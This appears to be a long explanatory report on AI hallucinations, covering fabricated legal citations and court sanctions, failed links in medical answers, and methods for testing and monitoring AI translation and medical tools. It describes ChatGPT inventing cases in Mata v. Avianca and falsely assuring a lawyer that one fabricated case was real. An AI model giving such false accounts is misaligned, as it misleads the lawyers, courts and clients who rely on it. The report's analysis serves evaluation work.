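A chatbot's statement can be true even if the source it cites doesn't support it. For example, a chatbot may correctly say that a medicine can cause drowsiness but cite a page that discusses only the medicine's price. A patient who follows the link can't confirm the claim, and a wrong dose that cites a respectable hospital's page looks just as trustworthy.

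In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems with web search and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.

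In a separate test of three models, health was among the worse subjects for failed links. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 17.4% of the time for health questions, compared with 4.0% for mathematics. These figures include pages that once existed and have since disappeared, which are as little help as invented ones to a patient trying to check a dose.

A source can exist and support the claim but still be wrong for the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats this as a separate question, which depends on factors such as how old the evidence is and which patients it covers. For example, a trial in adults may fully support an answer about a medicine, but a parent who follows that answer could still harm a child.

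## Non-existent cases and false quotations in court filings

Reviewers rarely look up the references in a scientific paper, but in a lawsuit the opposing lawyer gains by exposing a false one. By late November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court cases involving material that AI had invented or misreported. People without a lawyer filed most of it. The number of new cases has fallen since the start of the year, but research tools built for lawyers can still cite a real case as support for something the court never decided.

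### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and they needed cases to support this.

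In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed how the lawyers came to cite invented cases. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine, and first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT answered that this depended on the country's law, then stated that bankruptcy did pause the limit, but cited no cases. Schwartz asked for supporting case law, then for specific federal rulings, then for more cases, wording each request as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT made them up.

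Schwartz was not licensed to appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked the style but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel could not find the missing cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT.

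One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of real judges. It began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but became a complaint by Anish Varghese that the airline had denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. Its docket number and page reference belonged to two other cases. It also cited cases that did not exist and real cases that were irrelevant to the point. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confused the District of Columbia with Washington state and cited itself as precedent.

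Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. ChatGPT had generated this answer in the same way as the case, so the answer was no evidence that the case was real. Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when he had asked. The first suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on the case. In the second, he asked only after Castel had threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was invented. By then he had looked for *Varghese* himself, failed to find it and told nobody.

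On 22 June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based the penalty on their bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. He also dismissed Mata's suit, Above the Law reported. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, but quickly corrected it.

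### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the *AI Hallucination Cases* database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the version updated on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 (68%) were American. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334.

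The American share partly reflects how Charlotin finds cases, since US court records are easier to get. Other lists are hard to compare with Charlotin's. A Canadian count found 211 invented cases in 111 decisions, so its total depends on whether one counts citations or decisions. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries by late October, some of them only suspected or disputed.

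People representing themselves account for 59% of the American entries and lawyers for 39%, by Vaquill's count. The rest involve experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the British entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. The remainder are mixed or unclear. About a quarter of the British entries come from employment tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer.

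Invented cases are by far the most common error on record. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 early entries. Among 50 entries that Charlotin dated 13 to 26 January 2026, some of which had several faults, 47 involved invented cases, 16 misrepresented a real source, 11 contained false quotations and two relied on overturned decisions. These proportions probably depend more on which errors courts notice than on which errors models make, because an invented case is much easier to detect than a misrepresented one.

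### Why the count is not an error rate

The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored without comment, or that disappeared when the parties settled. Some of its entries record only a warning, and the January list appears to include one Maryland case twice under slightly different names.

Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose they file 100,000 in one year, 1% of these contain an invented case, and courts mention one in ten of those. The database gains 100 entries. The next year people file 400,000, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts mention one in five of those. The database gains 400 entries, although the error rate has halved.

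The same problem affects the recent fall in new cases. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with a little over 200. But the recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases come from before 2026. The database had only 690 in mid-December 2025, so most of the other 254 must be older decisions added late.

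Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. That is a reasonable view of the total, given how many documents courts receive, but it is less reassuring about errors that are hard to see. A tool that finds real cases more reliably will produce fewer citations that fail a database search, even if it misreads them.

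### Which lawyers and which tools

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices responsible, 50% were lawyers practising alone and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Small firms often have cheaper research subscriptions, as Schwartz's did, and nobody to check a lawyer's work. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, so the figures do not show that their lawyers use AI more carefully.

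Courts usually do not establish which tool a lawyer used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT has far more users than any legal product, so these counts don't measure which is safer.

### How legal research tools fail

Most legal research tools retrieve real decisions from a database. This should prevent most invented cases, but their answers can still be wrong in other ways.

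A tenant's lawyer might ask a model whether a landlord can keep a deposit when the tenant leaves early. A search for similar wording may return a decision about an office lease, where different rules apply. Even if the search returns the right decision, the model may present the landlord's argument as the court's conclusion. Judges describe the losing side's case at length before rejecting it, so a few paragraphs taken out of context can suggest the opposite of what the court decided.

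The decision may also be out of date. When a higher court overrules a case, the text of the old decision stays the same, so it still matches the question just as well. The tool needs a separate record of how later courts treated the case, and the model has to use it. In the January entries, a lawyer in Georgia and a person representing themselves in Kansas had both relied on overturned decisions.

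*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI on more than 200 legal questions, with GPT-4 for comparison. The three legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or if its source did not support it, so these rates do not measure how many of the cited cases were invented. One answer from Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

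Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, replied that its own tests of Westlaw's tool, based on how customers use it, found about 90% accuracy. Magesh and colleagues included difficult questions and some with false premises, so both results could be right. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and the products have changed since. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared legal software suppliers' past and current claims about hallucinations and found that most had overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly.

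Courts still see errors from such products. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the appeal judges wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

Ordinary web searches now carry a similar risk, because many search engines put an AI answer above the results, and people who think they have only searched the web may see no reason to check for AI errors. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in Britain cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from one of these AI answers. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

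### When an immigration lawyer cites invented cases

A client who does not read English or know the law cannot check a lawyer's references, and in an immigration case may face deportation if the argument fails. In October 2025, the Guardian reported that a British barrister representing two Honduran sisters, who were seeking asylum from a criminal gang, had cited some cases that did not exist and others that were irrelevant. The judge concluded that he had used AI and dismissed the sisters' appeal, finding that nothing he had argued showed a legal mistake in the earlier decision. The sisters might also have lost with a properly researched argument, but they never got to present one.

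In California, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in *Xiong v. Wofford*, which appears to be a detained immigrant's petition for release. The Charlotin entry, from January 2026, records that the court ordered the lawyer to tell the client and the firm's staff about the errors. The client might never have known otherwise. The entry does not record whether the client was released.

The penalty can also leave clients without their lawyer. Vaquill reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It appears to be an immigration case, because American immigration files use "Lnu" for "last name unknown". A suspension protects future clients, but current clients have to find another lawyer while their deadlines keep running.

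### Errors in judges' own rulings

In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Lawyers had pointed out that the ruling included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Neals later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers.

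Cases involving judges are a very small part of the record. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted four American entries involving judges in 2025 and another four by late July 2026. Charlotin's list also includes an entry from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, where a judge was responsible for four invented cases. But a judge's errors are less likely to come to light than a lawyer's, because an opposing lawyer and a judge can both check a filing before anyone acts on it, while a ruling takes effect unless somebody challenges it. In the Canadian case that Mach reported, the man had to go to the Federal Court to overcome an adjudicator's invented citation.

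A ruling can also make an invented case look real. Once legal databases publish the ruling, a search for the case's name returns a genuine court document that cites it. A hurried lawyer may take that as confirmation that the case exists and cite it again.

### How penalties have grown

The largest penalties now far exceed the $5,000 in *Mata*, but the median is $3,000 across the 158 American entries involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar amount. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. How the lawyers behaved after someone questioned their citations comes up repeatedly in Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* and in Vaquill's account of the other orders.

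| Case | What the lawyers did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Stood by the invented cases | $5,000 and letters to the client and judges |
| *People v. Crabill*, November 2023 | Found the problem, did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the claims about the law | $110,204 in total |
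| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | Were not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Corrected the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, November 2026 | Removed the quotation marks from false quotations | $2,500 |

The filing in *Leiske* attributed false quotations to real cases, and the lawyer's attempted correction left its false account of those cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, as Brinsa notes. The court fined him personally and did not penalize the firm.

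Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, and that concealment, delay and blaming others often affect how severe it becomes. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, many of which the lawyer filed after learning of the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, and the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and still accepted responsibility.

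Some courts impose much harsher penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Californian lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

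Other judges do very little. A federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations and wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Lawyers cannot easily predict the penalty for a false citation, because similar errors bring a reminder in one court and a suspension in another.

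People without lawyers rarely pay large sums for these errors. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts were not imposing big fines on them. Of the 30 entries from January involving people who represented themselves, 15 recorded a warning and two recorded a fine or an order to pay costs. They can still lose their argument or their case. One judge refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a woman had produced with ChatGPT, and in a Texas case against a healthcare company, the recommendation was to dismiss the claim permanently. The list does not show whether that claim would have failed anyway.

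### Whether penalties deter false citations

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and judges' pleas. The number of new cases has fallen since then. Penalties are probably not the main reason, because Langham's figures for the United States show that courts fined people in a smaller share of cases in 2026 than in 2025.

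| | 2025 | 1 January–27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All US cases | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Some of the 2026 percentages will rise as courts finish pending cases. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing could still ruin their career, but the most likely results are a warning, a modest fine or no penalty.

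Charlotin's explanation that better models caused the decline fits the figures better than the explanation that penalties did. Better models would reduce errors by lawyers and other filers alike. Penalties should reduce lawyers' share of cases, because lawyers receive nearly all the heavy ones. That share barely changed between 2025 and July 2026. Comparing Langham's figures with Vaquill's suggests that lawyers were involved in a little over 40% of the American cases added between late July and mid-October.

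Penalties can only deter people who suspect that a citation may be false. Schwartz told Castel that he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. Few lawyers could credibly say that today, but a tenant or an asylum seeker using a chatbot for the first time still could, and is unlikely to have read about fines for lawyers. Heavy penalties for concealment give lawyers a good reason to admit the error once someone finds a false case, but they do less to make anyone check for false cases before filing.

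## Testing a system before and after it is put to use

An organisation can catch many errors, including false citations, by testing a system on its own kind of work before anyone relies on it. It has to keep testing afterwards because models and users change. A high average score does not show that a system is consistently right. In a November 2026 test of simple questions, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer a question correctly on every try. An organisation needs about 300 test cases without a failure to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

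### Building the test

Test inputs should resemble what the system's users will send it. According to Court and colleagues, the Arabic and Nepali speakers who tried the Ohio emergency centre's translation tool used phrases with typing errors, idioms, text abbreviations, unclear references and switches between languages. Interpreters helped with about 4,000 calls to that centre in 2024. A larger test could draw on those calls if staff removed the callers' personal details, although people speak differently from how they text.

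Public benchmarks rarely cover such users. *InclusionMed* (2026) reviewed 388 medical benchmarks and found that 88% included English. Of the 338 tasks whose country the reviewers could identify, 318 were set in the United States. Only 104 of the benchmarks came with enough material for others to repeat them. The paper re-ran eight, kept four and added one of its own, but none of these five mainly tests help for patients.

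Raters must be able to spot errors, so a translation test needs bilingual raters who compare the translation with the original. W3C's *MQM Terminology* calls these people editors and distinguishes them from reviewers, who may read only the translation. Raters of asylum summaries also need to know which facts decide a claim. Two raters should grade each output separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it, and then settle their differences.

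Before the test starts, the organisation should define how serious each kind of error is. Misspelling a town's name might be minor, while leaving out a threat or changing a dose is critical. Before reading the output, raters should also list the facts it has to contain, because a fluent summary can seem complete even when it leaves some of them out.

Testers should run each input through the system several times, with the settings and answer format that real users get. The dispute over ChatGPT Health's triage advice showed how much the format can matter. Testers should also give the same inputs to the human service that the system would replace, so that the organisation can compare the two.

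### Scoring a translation

Many translation researchers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A rater marks every error, gives it a type, such as mistranslation or omission, and grades its severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the method, gives default penalties of 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, used these penalties to score translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen:

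score = 100 − (total penalty ÷ number of words) × 100

A score of 95 or more counted as a high pass, 87 to just under 95 as a low pass, and anything below 87 as a fail. The table applies the scoring formula to three invented witness statements.

| Errors | Words | Total penalty | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minor, 1 major | 250 | 9 | 96.4 | High pass |
| 1 critical | 250 | 25 | 90.0 | Low pass |
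| 1 critical | 1,000 | 25 | 97.5 | High pass |

The critical error might be the "we" that should have been "I". This error is equally harmful in both statements, but the longer statement gets the best score in the table because the formula spreads the penalty over more words.

Zainaldin and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, under which a passage fails if it contains any critical error. The pass rate fell from 97% to 87% for an explanatory text and from 63% to 43% for a book of drug recipes. They consider the stricter rule appropriate for readers who cannot check the original. Most asylum officials and patients who receive a translation are in that position.

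The penalties are a matter of judgement. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) counts a critical error as 10 major ones, while the MQM defaults count it as five. Severity also depends on where the error falls. According to guidance from Transius, a centre for the study of legal translation in Geneva, even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage.

Short samples give unstable scores for translation quality. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, put the minimum for a stable score at more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, partly because trained linguists often disagree about a single sentence. They make an exception for samples that cover the whole text. A tribunal can therefore have a one-page letter checked from beginning to end, but the result will not show how well the tool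 translates other letters.

Automatic scores are cheaper than expert judgements but cruder. Zainaldin and colleagues compared seven such scores with experts' judgements of translations by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best had a correlation of 0.75 with the expert scores, but none could separate better translations from worse ones when all were fairly good. An automatic score may detect that a Somali translation has failed completely, but a high score is weak evidence that a Spanish translation of a leaflet has kept every "not".

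### Grading medical answers

Medical answers are harder to score because many different answers can be good. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, therefore gives each conversation its own rubric, a list of things a good answer should or should not contain. It has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A language model checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points.

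In OpenAI's published results, scores on HealthBench rose from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for GPT-5. By November 2026 the benchmark barely separated current models. *InclusionMed* dropped it because eight models' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less.

HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, uses 525 conversations with clinicians. About a third come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in OpenAI's first results, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The doctors' score measures how many rubric points their written replies earned, so it is weak evidence of how well they treat patients.

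The table shows newer models' results by type of task, from *InclusionMed*.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |

All ten leading models did best on communication, which is also the quality patients can best judge for themselves. Seven of the ten did worst on gathering and clarifying information, which a chatbot needs to do when someone types only "my head really hurts". DeepSeek's low safety score may be partly due to the test giving no credit when a provider's safety filter repeatedly blocked a reply.

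Partial credit can hide a dangerous answer. Suppose a rubric for that headache gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for mentioning bleeding around the brain, 5 for asking how suddenly the pain began and 5 for a clear explanation. An answer that does everything except advise emergency care scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring, in safety-critical cases, a separate yes-or-no check that the answer contains no dangerous recommendation.

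A rubric also misses anything its writers did not think of, so it matters who wrote and checked it. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of work with health records, 11 physicians reviewed all 100 tasks over several rounds. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses rubrics that its developer drafted alone, and physicians have not yet finished reviewing them.

Combining several tests into one score can also hide a poor result on one of them. Avoiding false answers counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58. If a model's score on that part fell from 90 to 50, its overall score would drop by only 4 points.

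### Checking a summary claim by claim

A rater checks a summary by splitting it into separate claims and looking for each one in the source. For example, "Six soldiers arrested him in March" makes claims about the number of soldiers, the arrest and the month. The rater marks each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it.

Checking each claim in a summary against the source finds fabrications and distortions but not omissions, so the rater also has to start from a list of the facts that matter and look for each one in the summary. If 19 of a summary's 20 claims are correct but it contains only 9 of the 12 facts that matter to the decision, the summary is 95% accurate and 75% complete. An organisation that publishes only the first figure will make the tool look much better than it is.

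Each claim can be true even when the events are in the wrong order. For example, a warning given after an arrest may seem to come before it, so the rater should also check the sequence of events. The method cannot reveal errors in the source itself, such as a wrong drug name in a transcript made by a speech recogniser.

*InclusionMed* includes a strict test with 312 difficult diagnostic cases. A model gets credit only if its main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis it gives. The test penalises unsupported additions, which often don't affect ordinary accuracy scores, but it does not measure whether a summary is complete.

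### Why averages hide rare failures

When a task has many steps, a small error rate at each step can leave a large share of the results wrong. *InclusionMed* ran ten leading models on PhysicianBench, where each case has several checkpoints. Together they passed 86% of the checkpoints but completed only about 50% of the cases without a failure.

An average can also combine many good results with a few disastrous ones. The Galen drug recipes scored 79.9 on average. Most of the recipe passages scored close to passages from the explanatory text, but all three models badly mistranslated two passages full of rare ingredient names. One of those translations had 13 critical errors and scored zero. A buyer who saw only the average might think the translations were mediocre throughout, and would not know to send ingredient lists to a human translator.

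Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people, and gave each question to 18 models six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a set four times.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right |
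|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual figure is higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking a question again can reveal an error only if the model sometimes answers that question correctly.

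Slight changes in wording could cause many more errors. In one set of four versions of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three caused few errors. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 67.6% of the time at its highest effort setting but only 35.3% at low effort. If an organisation tests a model at high effort and then deploys it at low effort, the test results won't show how well the deployed system performs.

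These figures do not predict error rates in asylum offices or hospitals. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On sets without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

### How many cases a test needs

A tool that passes 50 tests without a critical error may still make one in every 20 documents. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

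(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without an error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The approximation fails for very small tests. Ontario used two recordings to test each AI scribe. Even if a scribe made no errors on either, its error rate could still be as high as 78%. The bound also applies separately to each group of users. If a system makes no errors in 300 cases but only 10 of them are in Pashto, its error rate in Pashto could still be as high as 26%.

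When a test does find errors, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 203 Home Office summaries, 45 failed, a failure rate of 22.2%. The margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 16.5% to 27.9%. This interval is valid only if the specialists drew the summaries at random.

Suppose instead that 100 of the 203 summaries came from caseworkers who already had doubts about them, and 35 of those failed. The specialists chose the other 103 at random, and 10 failed. The total is still 45 out of 203, but the estimated failure rate from the random sample is about 10%, well outside the interval. Choosing short, simple interviews would instead make the estimate too low. Checking more summaries chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

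Lommel and colleagues note that errors in the same document tend to occur together. Three hundred sentences from ten letters therefore provide much less evidence than 300 letters. It is safest to count whole letters, interviews or consultations.

Comparing the machine with a human service takes even more cases. If professionals make a critical error in 1% of documents and the machine in 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 documents from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals can test that many documents for every language. A small test can still rule out a very poor tool, but similar results in a small test would not prove that the machine and the professionals are equally safe.

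### When a language model can do the grading

Having experts read thousands of answers is expensive, so many testers use an LLM to judge them. The evidence for this method is most favourable when the judge has a clear criterion or a known answer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about HealthBench answers roughly as often as doctors agreed with one another. In Humanity's First Exam, where the judge had the correct answer or a rubric, a second model audited the answers marked wrong, and its results suggested that only 3% might have been acceptable. The audit did not cover the answers marked right, so it could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

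Models used as judges have done worse on less definite questions and in other languages. The judge in the Taraaz study reported safety warnings that the answers did not contain. In Penda Health's clinics, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger drop in errors from AI Consult than doctors' ratings did.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon classify the causes of wrong answers, and the two chose the same cause 84% of the time. The researchers spot-checked the labels, but no human annotators validated them. The judges were also among the models being tested. *InclusionMed* has a similar weakness, because OpenAI models graded both of its reasoning tests and also took the top two places on them. They may be the best models, but a judge from another company would help to rule out bias.

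A judge's overall agreement with experts can be misleading when serious errors are rare. If experts find critical errors in 20 of 1,000 translations and the judge passes all 1,000, it agrees with the experts 98% of the time but catches none of the critical errors. Testers should instead measure what share of the critical errors found by experts the judge also caught, and how many good outputs it rejected.

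An LLM judge is therefore reasonable for routine grading once experts have checked it on the same task and in the same language, using a sample with enough serious errors to measure how many it misses. Experts should also keep grading a random sample of the outputs it passes. *EvidenceAgentBench*, whose judges have not yet been compared with physicians, sensibly warns that its scores do not measure safety and does not rank models when the gap between them is too small for the test to detect reliably.

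### Monitoring after release

A test before release cannot include everything that users will later send, so the organisation needs to keep having qualified people check random samples of real outputs against the source. It should publish how many outputs the tool produced, how many it checked and how it chose them.

Targeted checks are also useful. OKA, whose translators use AI to produce Wikipedia articles, has senior editors review samples, especially from newer translators, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*. After other people found errors, OKA added a second model to compare each draft with the original. It also recognised in hindsight that unusually high output in a short time had been a warning sign. Focusing on new or very fast translators will probably find more errors per hour of checking, but only the random sample shows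 how common errors are overall.

The people affected can report errors that no one checking a sample of outputs would recognise, such as a wrong name for a cousin, but only if they know that a machine was involved and can see what it wrote. People texting 911 in Ohio and asylum claimants in Britain cannot report errors this way, so a lack of complaints from them is almost no evidence of accuracy. Where people can complain, staff should trace each confirmed error to its cause and add the case to the test.

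An organisation should test a system again when its model changes, even if the supplier describes the change as an upgrade. The model may also change without the customer doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were working on their exam, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An organisation should record which version produced each output and keep a private set of test cases that developers cannot train on.

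The old and new models should then answer the same cases. Suppose the old model made 12 critical errors and the new one makes 10, but 8 of those 10 are in cases the old model got right. Staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong will not expect those eight errors, even though the total is slightly lower.

The organisation should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. For example, it might accept critical errors in at most 1% of documents, check 100 at random each week and suspend the tool if it finds four or more. If the true rate were 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, the tool would be suspended within two weeks about 93% of the time.

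Waiting for errors to reach a set number is too slow for the worst ones. If one summary omits an account of torture, the organisation should immediately search for similar cases, however few errors it has found that week. When it suspends a tool, it also has to review the decisions made since the last satisfactory check and contact the people affected. That review requires saved outputs, and the organisation can suspend the tool only if it still has interpreters, or staff with time to read the transcripts.

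## Automatic checks on answers, translations and references

Testing shows how often a system goes wrong, but a caseworker or patient needs to know whether the answer on the screen is wrong. Some programs check each output before anyone relies on it. They are good at finding references that do not exist and answers that change when the model tries again. They are much worse at detecting errors the model repeats every time, real sources that do not support the claim, and omitted facts.

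| Check | What the program compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference lookup | A reference and database records | Fabricated citations, wrong authors or dates | Real sources cited for the wrong point |
| Support check | A claim and the passage it cites | Unsupported citations | Errors in the source itself |
| Agreement | Answers from several models | One model's isolated mistake | Mistakes the models share |
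| Semantic entropy | Several answers from one model | Guesses that vary | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Back-translation | The original and a translation of the translation | Changes in meaning that survive the return trip | Errors that reverse on the way back |
| Quality estimation | The original and its translation | Clearly poor translations | Small changes with large consequences |
| Source links | Each sentence of a summary and lines in the source | Fabrications and distortions | Omissions |

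### One reference, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tells a clinic that home visits halve hospital admissions among children with asthma. It cites a 2021 paper by Osei and Lund, "Home visits and hospital admission in childhood asthma".

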